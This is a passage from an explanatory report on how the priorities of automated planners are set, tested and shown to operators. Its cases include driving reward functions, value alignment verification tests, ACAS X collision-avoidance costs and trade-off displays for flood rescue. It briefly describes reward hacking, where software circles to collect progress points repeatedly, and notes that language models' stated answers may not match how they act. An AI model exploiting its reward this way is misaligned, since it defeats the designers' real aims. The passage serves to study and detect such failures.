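so p is 100/101, which means 100 completed trips for every crash. The completed trips cover 1,000 km and the crashed one adds 5 km. The rule therefore ranks driving above staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once per 1,005 km. In general,

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

A designer who will accept no more than one crash per 500,000 km needs 49,999.5 completed trips per crash. If each completed trip earns a reward of 1, the crash penalty must be about 50,000. A penalty of 100 is too small by a factor of about 500, even though it looks severe next to the reward.

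The length of the trip matters as well, because the car earns its point per trip and not per kilometre:

| Total score of a drive that ends in a crash | Indifference point on 10 km trips | Indifference point on 2 km trips |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | One crash per 105 km | One crash per 21 km |
| −100 | One crash per 1,005 km | One crash per 201 km |
| −1,000 | One crash per 10,005 km | One crash per 2,001 km |
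| −50,000 | One crash per 500,005 km | One crash per 100,001 km |

If a company tunes its penalty on trips between towns and then uses the same rule, with the same numbers, for short trips in a city centre, it accepts five times as many crashes per kilometre.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine reward functions with the crash rates of American drivers. Even under the strictest function, software could crash about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be rated acceptable. The estimate is rough, since they multiplied the age group's police-reported crash rate by 37 to allow for alcohol, but it could be wrong by a large factor and all nine functions would still allow more crashes than a drunk teenager has. One of the nine also came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less.

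Researchers set low crash penalties because software that is just learning to drive crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but they see it as a problem with the training. Engineers can start with software that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. An approver should therefore ask which penalty was in force at the end of training and test that one.

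The calculation also works for the flood team. The formula gives 2 points for rescuing a resident who would otherwise wait more than three hours and takes off 50 for an injury to a rescuer, so the boat goes out as long as the chance of an injury is below 2/50, or 4%. If the resident would otherwise wait only two hours, the rescue is worth 1 point and the limit is 2%. An approver can ask the crews about these odds without mentioning the weights. If a crew would refuse to go out at 4%, the formula has a fault, or at least the crew disagrees with whoever chose the 50.

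Governments publish figures that could serve as an outside check on how a driving system weighs deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, the amount it uses to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against money. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every item in a driving score in currency, so that nobody has to invent weights. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 to the passenger and death is the only harm considered, the benefit equals the harm at one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. This is a break-even rate, not a safety target, and an approver could reasonably demand far fewer deaths.

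### Missing items, double counting and shortcuts

Anything a rule leaves out has no effect on the score. If a driving rule gives points for progress and none for comfort, the car may accelerate and brake hard enough to make its passengers ill. A tester can find such gaps by scoring pairs of outcomes that differ in only one respect. If both get the same score but people would never call them equal, the rule is probably missing an item. For example, a rule that doesn't score injuries would give the same score to two flood plans that differ only in whether a resident is hurt.

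Double counting is harder to fix. If a driving rule has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, it counts a dented bumper twice. Deleting either penalty would leave a gap, because the collision penalty also covers harm to other people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into its parts and removing only the part for the car's own repairs. A tester who can see the separate terms can look for double counting by changing one outcome and counting how many terms change.

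Some terms score behaviour that people don't value for its own sake. Designers often add them because the behaviour usually leads to good results and software learns faster with frequent feedback. This practice is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications. For example, the software gained points for staying near the centre of the lane or lost points for changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the cars kept to the middle of the track, which the researchers who built them acknowledged was not the fastest line. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best behaviour unchanged. An approver who finds a shaping term should ask whether the designers used one of these forms and whether they can report results with the term switched off.

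Odd behaviour can also reveal a loophole in the scoring rule. In a common example, software that earns points for progress learns to move in circles, collecting the same points repeatedly without reaching its goal. A tester can edit the odd behaviour out of a recorded run and score both versions. If the original scores higher, the rule rewards that behaviour, and more training will probably make it worse.

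Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had chosen some items and weights, trained the software, watched it drive, and adjusted the function until they were satisfied. Weights chosen this way suit one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads, so they may produce behaviour nobody has seen after a longer training run or in another town. Adjustment is reasonable when a bad drive reveals something people care about that the function had left out, because the new version then measures outcomes better. It is less reasonable when the designer knows only that the car seemed to drive better with a weight of 7 than with 5. A test on fresh cases, the last step of the procedure, is the main protection against weights that suit only the conditions in which they were tuned.

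### A driving test for values

These calculations need scores, but a supplier may refuse to provide them, or the planner may be a trained network with no readable formula. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the shortest list of questions that could replace the formula. They compare the list to a driving test because a person could give the same test to any machine.

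They first define what passing should mean. Let V*(s) be the highest score that any behaviour could earn from situation s, by the person's own reward function, and let V(s) be what the machine's behaviour earns by that same function. The machine is aligned to within ε if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

When ε is 0, the machine always does as well as possible by the person's standards. Its weights can still differ from the person's, since many sets of weights lead to the same choices.

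A few questions can establish this only under two assumptions. The machine must act so as to maximise some reward function, and that function must be a weighted sum of features that the tester also knows. Each question asks which of two courses of action the machine ranks higher. If it ranks X above Y, its list of weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ(X) − Φ(Y)) > 0

where Φ lists how much of each feature a course of action contains, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Every answer rules out some sets of weights. The test needs enough questions to rule out all the sets that could lead to bad choices, and it can drop any question whose answer follows from the others.

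In one example, a robot has to cross an island made of squares. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each ordinary square and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to test its priorities. The first is whether it would rather reach the goal than wander over more ordinary squares, and the second is whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water. If the assumptions hold, any robot that answers both correctly will take a best route from every square.

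For the flood team's three plans, a tester could predict the machine's choice without seeing its weights, by asking only whether it ranks plan A above plan B. Plan C can't come first in a weighted sum with positive weights, so a machine that uses one and ranks plan A above plan B will choose plan A.

The same example shows what happens when an assumption is false. Suppose the machine squares the number of people left waiting and multiplies it by 0.72, with the other weights unchanged. Plan A scores 2.62 and plan B scores 2.5, so the machine answers the question correctly. But plan C scores highest, at 2.68, so the boats set out on that plan.

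Brown and colleagues also tried their method in a driving simulator, where the person's values were not written down. Their software recorded which drive in each pair a simulated person preferred, then reduced the answers to a test. The best tests classified every machine correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 recorded preferences. A pilot test using real people's preferences was 72% accurate, which is too low for approving a machine that could injure someone.

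The method also cannot give exact verification if the tester can only watch what the machine does, because the machine might act differently the next time it is in the same situation. A machine that gives every outcome the same value has no reason to prefer any action, and it could pass the test by luck. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting the situations to watch. The most accurate came close to perfect in small grid worlds, but none can guarantee the result.

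The assumption of shared features also fails for many learned planners, such as the one whose representation meant that a block's angle hardly affected the score. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complicated as the designers like, and that robots can be built to detect when their features don't explain a person's instructions. Language models present a different problem, because their answers to a questionnaire may not match how they act.

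A test for one town may not cover another. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments can cover an unlimited family of environments if the tester can design both freely and see everything the machine would do in them. No rescue service could do that with a real planner. A short list of questions is more useful for rejecting a machine than for approving one, because a wrong answer gives the approver a specific pair of plans to take back to the supplier, while the meaning of a perfect score depends on assumptions that the questions don't test.

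### The costs inside ACAS X

Engineers have published an unusually full account of how they tested and changed the priorities of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them to climb, descend or level off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began the research in 2009, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did much of the work. ACAS X was meant to replace TCAS II, which large airliners around the world must carry.

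TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. Engineers had adjusted these rules over many years, and nobody could explain some of them anymore. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one update with only a few changes took nearly six years. TCAS also assumed that pilots would respond in a standard way. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one pilot descended on a controller's orders after TCAS had told him to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as TCAS had instructed. The software did not reverse that instruction, and the two aircraft collided.

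ACAS X replaces the rules with a probabilistic model and a list of penalties. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) lists five quantities that describe an encounter: the time until a possible collision, the difference in height, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the state of the pilot's response to any instruction. The model gives probabilities for what happens next, allowing for pilots who respond late and aircraft that change course.

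*ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) describes a briefing in which an engineer working for the FAA gave example weights. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a weight of −1. An alert has a weight of −0.01, and being clear of conflict earns a reward of 0.0001. The engineers could adjust these numbers to change the system's behaviour.

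*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how a computer turns the model and the penalties into instructions. The computer starts at the moment of the possible collision and works backwards. Suppose that one step earlier, giving no instruction would leave a 60% chance of a near collision, and an instruction to climb would leave a 10% chance. With the example weights, the penalty is 0.60 for giving no instruction and 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 for the instruction to climb. The computer stores "climb" for that situation, along with its penalty of 0.11, and uses that penalty when it calculates the step before. It repeats this for as many as 10 million situations, which takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system just looks up the stored instruction once a second.

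The example weights imply that one near collision counts as much as 100 alerts, a trade-off that a pilot or a regulator could discuss. Ignoring later steps, an alert is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than 1 percentage point. The software would alert if that cut the chance from 3% to 0.5%, but not if it cut it from 0.8% to 0.1%. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), Lincoln Laboratory estimates that an actual collision is about a tenth as likely as a near one. On that estimate, the weights treat one collision as equal to 1,000 alerts.

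The software's behaviour depends only partly on the costs. In a simplified version of the system, the software never alerted during the last five seconds before a possible collision, because pilots in the model took exactly five seconds to respond and a late alert could do no good. Allowing for faster responses brought the late alerts back. A tester who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the software gave too little weight to collisions. The same version also delayed its alert when the other aircraft was at almost the same height. This surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years, but waiting a moment to see which aircraft would end up higher avoided instructions that the software would later have had to reverse.

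### Nine rounds of tuning

A system that alerted all the time could keep aircraft apart, but pilots and controllers couldn't work with it. More than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations, often because one aircraft is passing another at a planned vertical distance of 500 feet. Holland and colleagues therefore measured safety, disruption to normal traffic, and whether pilots would accept the instructions. They required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

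The developers measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. They estimated it from millions of simulated encounters, based on nine months of radar recordings. For the other measures, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They also examined hundreds of encounters by hand and used a flight simulator to check the timing of alerts. After each round, they ranked the faults, changed the costs and ran everything again.

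| Measure | Early versions of ACAS X | Version after nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio (3.60% for TCAS) | Well below TCAS | 1.48% |
| Instructions to climb or descend that disrupt the flight | More than TCAS | 28% fewer than TCAS |
| Reversals, such as "climb" followed by "descend" | Nearly five times as many as TCAS | About two-thirds fewer than TCAS |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's height | 54% more than TCAS | 53% fewer than TCAS |

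The first version was already safer than TCAS, so an approver who looked only at the risk ratio would have accepted it. But in one encounter it reversed its instructions ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. Pilots find even one reversal confusing, and they are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter. They also added a penalty that grows with the difference between the instruction and what the aircraft is already doing, so the software now favours "level off" when that is enough.

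An infinite penalty on a second reversal means that the system never issues one, even if the model predicts that it would prevent a collision. That may well be right, because a pilot who has heard three contradictory orders may not follow the last one. But it is a judgement about pilots, and a better model of how they respond could change it.

This process resembles the trial and error that Knox and colleagues criticise, but the team kept its measures of success separate from the costs it was adjusting, set minimum standards for every measure, and tested on far more cases than anyone could watch. However, it measured the final alert rates on the same recorded encounters that had guided the tuning, so the gains could be smaller elsewhere. Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier version, which issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways,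 because the model didn't include such approaches. The engineers later produced separate costs for them.

Committees of two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, developed the technical standard, so no single person approved these priorities. RTCA finished a version for airliners, ACAS Xa, in 2018, and the FAA has approved it (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). European rules did not recognise it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they couldn't certify in Europe. In January 2026, the NTSB reported that no airline was yet using ACAS Xa.

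Draft guidance from the FAA leaves pilots with full responsibility and authority for the safety of the flight. But airlines train them to immediately obey an instruction to climb or descend, even if a controller has told them to do something else. The pilot is therefore responsible for a choice that depends on costs a committee set years earlier.

### Alerts that the software suppressed

On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB raised many concerns, including the design of the helicopter route, the controllers' workload and the reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also examined why the airliner's collision-avoidance system had not told the crew to climb.

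The airliner carried TCAS II, not ACAS X. About 20 seconds before the collision, TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic", a warning that gives no direction and that pilots learn not to act on by itself. TCAS would normally have followed this with an instruction to climb or descend as the danger grew, but it suppresses these instructions when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground, as the airliner was. The NTSB concluded that the system had worked as designed, but that its design had made it ineffective.

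Wagner, who led the NTSB's group on the aircraft's systems, describes the cut-off as a trade-off to reduce needless alerts. When engineers chose the height, aircraft waiting to take off could trigger instructions in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the software could now ignore those aircraft, but nobody lowered the cut-off. The NTSB warns that frequent nuisance alerts may dull the response to a real one, and cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts air traffic controllers receive are a nuisance.

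In effect, the cut-off makes the cost of an instruction infinite below 900 feet. At 950 feet, the software weighs an instruction against the danger, but at 850 feet it stays silent even if a collision is almost certain. ACAS Xa has the same cut-off, although its designers spent fifteen months tuning its other priorities. Rosenkrans explains that the software applies this limit during the flight, outside the precomputed table of costs. A tester could therefore check every cost in the table without finding the limit. Testing the same encounter at 950 and 850 feet would reveal it, even if the tester didn't know why the engineers had put it there.

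For the NTSB's investigation, Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times under each of several conditions, varying the sensor errors. It assumed that the pilots would ignore the traffic warning and obey any instruction after five seconds. When it let TCAS issue instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 65%. ACAS Xa with the same lower limit reduced the risk by more than 90% compared with unmodified TCAS. With its present limit, ACAS Xa would have given the traffic warning about eight seconds earlier, but no instruction to climb.

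The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on airliners and study whether the cut-off can be lowered safely. The simulations can't answer that question because they replayed only one encounter, which had ended in disaster. Someone still has to count the needless instructions that a 300-foot limit would produce during ordinary landings, and decide how many are acceptable to avoid one collision.

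## Showing operators what the machine is trading off

An airline pilot who hears "climb" has seconds to act and no time to ask why, but a flood team's leader may have a minute or two between the planner's proposal and the boats' departure. The leader could use that time to correct the planner, because they may know about a blocked street or want to give more weight to people stuck on roofs than the formula does. But a leader who sees only "plan A" can't tell whether either would change the ranking of plans.

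### A display for the flood leader

To judge a ranking, an operator needs to see:

- which plans the software compared
- what it predicts for each plan, in units the operator already uses
- the weight on each outcome
- the best plan it rejected
- what would have to change for another plan to come first

For plans A and B, most of this fits into one table.

| Outcome | Plan A | Plan B | Weight | Effect on plan A's lead |
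|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached within an hour | 6 | 4 | +1 each | +2 |
| Chance of one rescuer being injured | 1% | 3% | −0.5 per percentage point | +1 |
| People left waiting over three hours | 2 | 0 | −1 each | −2 |
| **Score** | **3.5** | **2.5** | | **+1** |

The last column shows that plan A ranks first but makes two people wait, which the scores alone don't show. The table gives the weight on injuries per percentage point because few leaders think in expected injuries.

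The leader also needs to know how easily the ranking could change. The display should show that plan B wins if each long wait counts for more than 1.5 points. Plan A stays first for any positive weight on injuries, probably the most contentious number in the formula, because it is also the safest plan. A leader who disagrees with the current weight of 50 can therefore wait until after the flood to dispute it.

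Changes in the predictions matter just as much. Plan A's advantage over plan B would disappear if it reached five people instead of six, left a third person waiting, or if its risk of injury rose to 3%. If the leader has just heard that a fallen tree blocks the way to one of the six, the two plans are tied.

The number of plans on the screen also needs testing. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people who oversee automated systems, found that the number of actions they could choose from significantly affected how responsible they felt, how accurately they decided and how long they took.

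### What 4D/RCS operators could see and change

Albus and colleagues intended the operator interface of 4D/RCS to reach every node. It could display information from any sensory processing, world modelling or value judgement process. Operators could view the vehicle's intended path, maps marked with friendly and enemy forces, and the vehicle's plans, either before or while it carried them out.

Operators could halt the vehicle, change its priorities, speed or whole mission, adjust parameters, verify targets, and authorise the use of weapons. They could also drive it by remote control or make it proceed one step at a time.

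Each vehicle carries its own copies of the nodes above it in the chain of command, in case it loses contact with its superiors. Commanders can also connect through these copies, so a platoon commander can look at the plan for the next hour without reading steering commands. Similarly, a flood leader needs the task manager's ranking, not each boat's course.

To show trade-offs, a builder would have to add to this design, because the planning loop keeps only the best plan found so far. Once the node rejects plan B, it no longer has that plan or its predictions. Storing the runner-up would help, but in a real search it may be almost identical to the winning plan, with one boat leaving thirty seconds later. The communication link's bandwidth also matters, because it determines how often the display updates and how late the information arrives. When the vehicle replans every five seconds, an operator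 on a slow link may be studying a ranking that the vehicle has already replaced.

### Contrasting a plan with its rivals

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, avoid near-copies by searching for rival plans that differ from the winner in a way people care about. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" Their example is a robot that crosses a building and has to weigh its travel time against collisions and against intruding on people in private areas. The method has five steps:

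1. The designer describes each concern in everyday words and links it to one part of the cost function. The total cost is the sum of kᵢ × QAᵢ, where QAᵢ is the predicted amount of concern i and kᵢ is its weight.
2. The planner finds the plan with the lowest total cost.
3. For each concern, the software looks for a plan that improves it by at least a set amount, δᵢ. Among the plans that qualify, it picks the one that does best on the other concerns.
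4. If no plan qualifies, the explanation states that the chosen plan is already the best possible on that concern.
5. Otherwise the software fills in a sentence template with what the rival plan would improve, what it would make worse, and the judgement that the improvement isn't worth the loss.

For example, the robot might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because it would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. Some concerns, such as intrusiveness, have no natural unit, so a total in "intrusiveness points" would be meaningless. The software therefore counts the locations at each level of intrusiveness, and reports that the robot will be non-intrusive at five and somewhat intrusive at two.

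In the flood example, plan A is already the best on people reached and on risk, so another plan can beat it only on long waits. If δ is one person, plans B and C both qualify, and the software picks plan C because it scores higher on the other two outcomes (3.4 against 2.5). The leader would read that plan C leaves one person with a long wait instead of two, but reaches 1.6 fewer people within the hour and raises the chance of an injury from 1% to 2%. If δ is two people, only plan B qualifies.

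This is useful because a leader with only a slider for w would never find plan C. But whoever sets δ decides which rejected plan the leader sees. If δ is too small, the leader sees the near-copies again. Sukkerd and colleagues leave the choice of δ to each application, and suggest it could come from the user's question.

### Whether people can spot a mismatch

The study tested the explanations on 106 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It excluded seven whose answers to check questions showed that they hadn't understood the task, which left 49 in a control group and 50 who received explanations. Each participant got a cost profile, such as $1 for each second of travel, and treated it as their own priorities. They then saw three delivery routes proposed by the robot and judged whether each was the best available under that profile. The robot had planned with the same priorities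 in half the scenarios and with different ones in the rest.

Both groups saw the route on a map with its predicted travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The second group also saw one to three alternative routes and the reasons for rejecting them. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Odds are easy to misread as probabilities, so the table converts the published regression results into the probability that a typical participant answers a typical question correctly.

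| Robot's priorities | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, participants who faced a mismatched robot did slightly worse than chance, and they were about as confident as when the priorities matched. A flood leader who sees only plan A and its predictions is in a similar position. The explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

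The priorities weren't really the participants' own. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020), which describes a similar study, explains why researchers supply the priorities. In many fields only experts have real preferences between plans, and experts are hard to recruit. The paper also notes that this conflicts with the purpose of such tools, which is to help people who can't write their preferences down as a formula. The study by Sukkerd and colleagues therefore shows that people can check a machine against a price list, which is easier than checking it against a vague sense that waiting is worse than the formula allows.

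The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanatory sentences from the effect of seeing another route. Participants were allowed a calculator, so they could have calculated the other route's cost and noticed that it was lower. If that comparison is what helped, a display could omit the sentences and show the best rejected plan with its numbers.

### One bar for each aim

These displays need a formula with separate terms. Many trained systems produce only a single number for each action, the total reward they expect to follow. Reward decomposition splits that number into parts:

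Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the software expects if it takes action a in state s, and each part counts only one kind of reward. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple war game to study this:

1. They divided the score into six types, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.
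2. During training, the software received a separate score for each type.
3. A separate neural network for each type learned to predict the future total of that type.
4. The software added up the six predictions for each possible action and chose the action with the highest sum.
5. The display drew the six predictions as bars beside each action.

The bars accurately show how the software chooses, because it chooses by adding up the same six numbers. But designers must decide on the types before training.

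An operator can compare two actions by subtracting one set of bars from the other. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a reward difference explanation, and the last column of the flood table is one. The survey also lists a more compact form, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the fewest advantages that together outweigh the disadvantages. For plan A this form is no shorter, because the 2 points for people reached only cancel the 2 lost for waiting, and the lower risk is also needed to explain why the plan scores higher.

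Anderson and colleagues studied 124 people who had never studied computer science or taken a course in AI. In two-hour sessions, participants predicted 14 of the software's moves, saw what it did, and then described how it made decisions. Each person saw the bars, maps that highlighted what the software was responding to, both, or neither. People who saw both gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Those who saw the bars, with or without the maps, also did better than those who didn't. But no group showed any sign of getting better at predicting the next move during the session.

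The bars also revealed a fault that wasn't visible in the software's behaviour. The software attacked friendly forts only when it had no other option, but it often predicted heavy penalties for harming them even when it was about to attack an enemy. Its predictions still reflected penalties from the random moves it had tried while learning. Only eight participants pointed this out, all of whom had seen the bars. Most of those who saw the bars didn't mention it, so a display like this can help an attentive operator find a fault but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

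*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that bar charts splitting the software's expected reward into its components helped people work out which rewards the software prioritised, in both a driving simulator and Pac-Man. Adding a summary of the software's behaviour was no more helpful than showing the charts alone.

Later work extends the method. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also shows when the software predicts each part of the reward will arrive, which could reveal a preference for early results like the one hidden in Semantic World Models. *Strategy Masking* (2025) uses the split to switch off individual aims, such as lying in a game, and reports that finer splits needed larger networks. Rajapakse's *TREX* (2026) explains trade-offs by tracing them to patterns in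 the software's recorded behaviour, and tests this approach on simulated walking and swimming robots.

### Answering the question the operator asked

An operator who asks why the boats are following plan A usually has some other plan in mind. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied software that chooses actions based on its beliefs, goals and preferences. In his example, an office robot fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you fetch your card?" contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the robot prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. The answer to "why your own card and not a colleague's?" needs only two reasons, that the robot had its own card and that it prefers to use that one.

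He then described a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone to participants who received full explanations, contrastive ones or none, and analysed 104 responses. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Trust without an explanation fell in between and did not differ significantly from trust with either kind. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation.

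Participants also compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the other two. Winikoff suggests that a contrastive answer may disappoint people if it addresses an alternative they hadn't considered. In one scenario where participants preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may be what participants wanted to know. He recommends letting users name the alternative. A flood leader should likewise be able to select any plan on the list, or sketch a new one, and see it compared with plan A.

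Trained planners can also be used to show how the world would have to differ for the machine to do what the user wanted. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a second world model alongside Dreamer's usual one and ran it backwards. Given the action the user expected, it generates a picture of the surroundings in which the planner would have chosen that action. For a flood planner, this could be a map with a third person on a roof, for which plan B would have ranked first.

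Researchers moved, blocked or removed an object in a version of Crafter, which caused software to fail at making coffee, and showed 70 people four videos of the failures. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, against 27% for those who saw only the video and snapshots from it, and they took no longer. When the missing object wasn't essential to the recipe, the gain was smaller in absolute terms, with 27% right against 3%. Both world models learn from the same experience, so the pictures are likely to be least reliable in situations that were rare in that experience, which is where an operator would most want them.

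### Triage under time pressure

The participants in these studies could take their time. van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, gave people less of it. Seven health professionals sorted simulated patients in a pandemic, sending each to intensive care, to a ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. After a round alone, the professionals worked in three kinds of team, always in the same order:

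| Team design | Who decided | What the professionals reported |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The professional, with the software's advice | Most felt in control and responsible |
| Shared work | The software took routine cases and passed on moral ones, and the professional could change the division | They felt some control, but most struggled to keep an overview |
| Supervision | The software, using priorities the professional had set beforehand | They felt no control and not responsible for its decisions |

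The software offered explanations throughout, such as how confident it was, which features of a patient had influenced it, or why it ranked one kind of care above another. The professionals said afterwards that these were useful, but they hardly read them during the task. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". People most often asked for an explanation when the software disagreed with them.

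The researchers had derived the system's advice from the choices of ten non-experts and had written the explanations for it by hand. Many participants changed their minds when the advice differed from their own opinion, because they thought it represented what doctors in general would do. One said that all those other doctors probably knew best.

In the other two designs, the software followed each professional's answers to a short questionnaire about age, profession, gender and family. It started from a score of 3, 2 or 1 for severe, average or mild symptoms, added or subtracted 0.25 for each stated preference depending on whether the patient matched it, and recommended intensive care at 2.5 or above. If a professional gives priority to people under 60, medical workers and parents, a severely ill patient with none of these characteristics scores 2.25 and goes to a ward, while a patient with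 average symptoms and all three scores 2.75 and goes to intensive care. I doubt that anyone who gave those answers intended this result, but several professionals trusted the software because it followed their answers.

Setting priorities in advance through the questionnaire also didn't make any of the professionals feel that they had controlled the software, although the questionnaire had determined many of the decisions. Teams that rely on a leader to set w and then take responsibility for the results may have the same problem. van der Waa and colleagues suggest that software could simulate the consequences of a setting. For example, a leader who moves w from 1 to 2 could immediately see which boats would have gone elsewhere in the last three floods.

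With seven participants and a fixed order of designs, the study can't separate the effect of the designs from the effects of practice or fatigue. Two of the seven also thought patients arrived faster than they would in reality.

### Too much information, and the wrong information

One way to reduce overload is to explain less often. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) proposes explaining an action only when it is likely to surprise the person. The software treats an action as expected if it follows directly from an order, if it usually accompanies another action, or if the person has seen the same sequence before. This would suit a busy leader, but people also get used to bad decisions. If the planner leaves the same two houses until last every night, by the third night the software treats this as expected and stops explaining it. The software should therefore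 also explain trade-offs when the stakes are high or when two plans are nearly tied, even if the choice looks familiar.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, warn that too little information also causes problems, because operators may rely on a robot when they shouldn't or ignore it when it is right. They add that an explanation can bias the decision it is meant to inform. Sukkerd and colleagues' template has this weakness, because it ends with the claim that the gain isn't worth the loss. A display could show the gain and the loss and leave that judgement to the leader.

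An explanation can also mislead even when its components add up to the correct score. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite the code of an existing reward function so that it returns several named components instead of one score. This could save a lot of work on older systems, but checking that the components always add up to the original score isn't enough. For example, a rewritten flood formula might combine people reached and people left waiting into one component called "rescue benefit", which would be 4 for both plans. With injury penalties of 0.5 and 1.5, the scores would still be 3.5 and 2.5. The plans would look equally good for residents, with one safer for the crew, and the leader would never learn that plan A leaves two people waiting. Someone who knows what the team cares about has to approve the list of components as well as the arithmetic.

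### Trust in a machine that is wrong

Designers often judge explanations by whether they increase trust, but more trust is a good sign only if the machine deserves it. In the coffee experiment by Singh and colleagues, people who saw the generated pictures reported more trust, although the software had failed in every video. One survey question referred to "the tool", so some participants may have been rating the explanations rather than the coffee-maker. The researchers treated the higher trust as a success either way.

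Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but recovered better over time when the robot gave one. This recovery helps a team if the robot had a good reason to refuse, but if its priorities were wrong, a plausible explanation would restore trust that the robot should have lost.

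A better test is to plant errors. Verhagen and colleagues propose sorting an operator's responses by whether an intervention was needed and whether it happened, and responses to rankings can be sorted the same way. Suppose leaders see 40 rankings, 20 of which use weights that contradict the service's policy. With the old display, they reject 12 of the faulty rankings and 4 of the sound ones. With a new display, they reject 8 faulty rankings and 1 sound one. They now reject fewer sound rankings and would probably report more trust, but they miss 12 faulty rankings instead of 8. Whether the new display is better depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a needless rejection, and the service should decide that before it looks at the results.

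The test should also include leaders planning without the software and the software planning without a leader. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, cite a meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions.

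## Supervising priorities in use and changing them

Once the boats are out, the leader can't study a table for every ranking, so somebody has to decide in advance which choices the software may make alone and which it must refer to a person. In the five-level team, people do this by setting each node's authorised power.

### Authorised power and referral

A node's authorised power, the actions it may take without referring to its superior, includes prohibitions as well as permissions. A superior node can change it temporarily if its own predictions allow. A node that receives a new task goes through these steps:

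1. It checks that the task is within its authorised power.
2. It draws up plans and ranks them.
3. It checks the top plan against its authorised power.
4. If it may carry out that plan, it does so and sends new tasks to the nodes below.
5. If not, it tries the next plan on the list.
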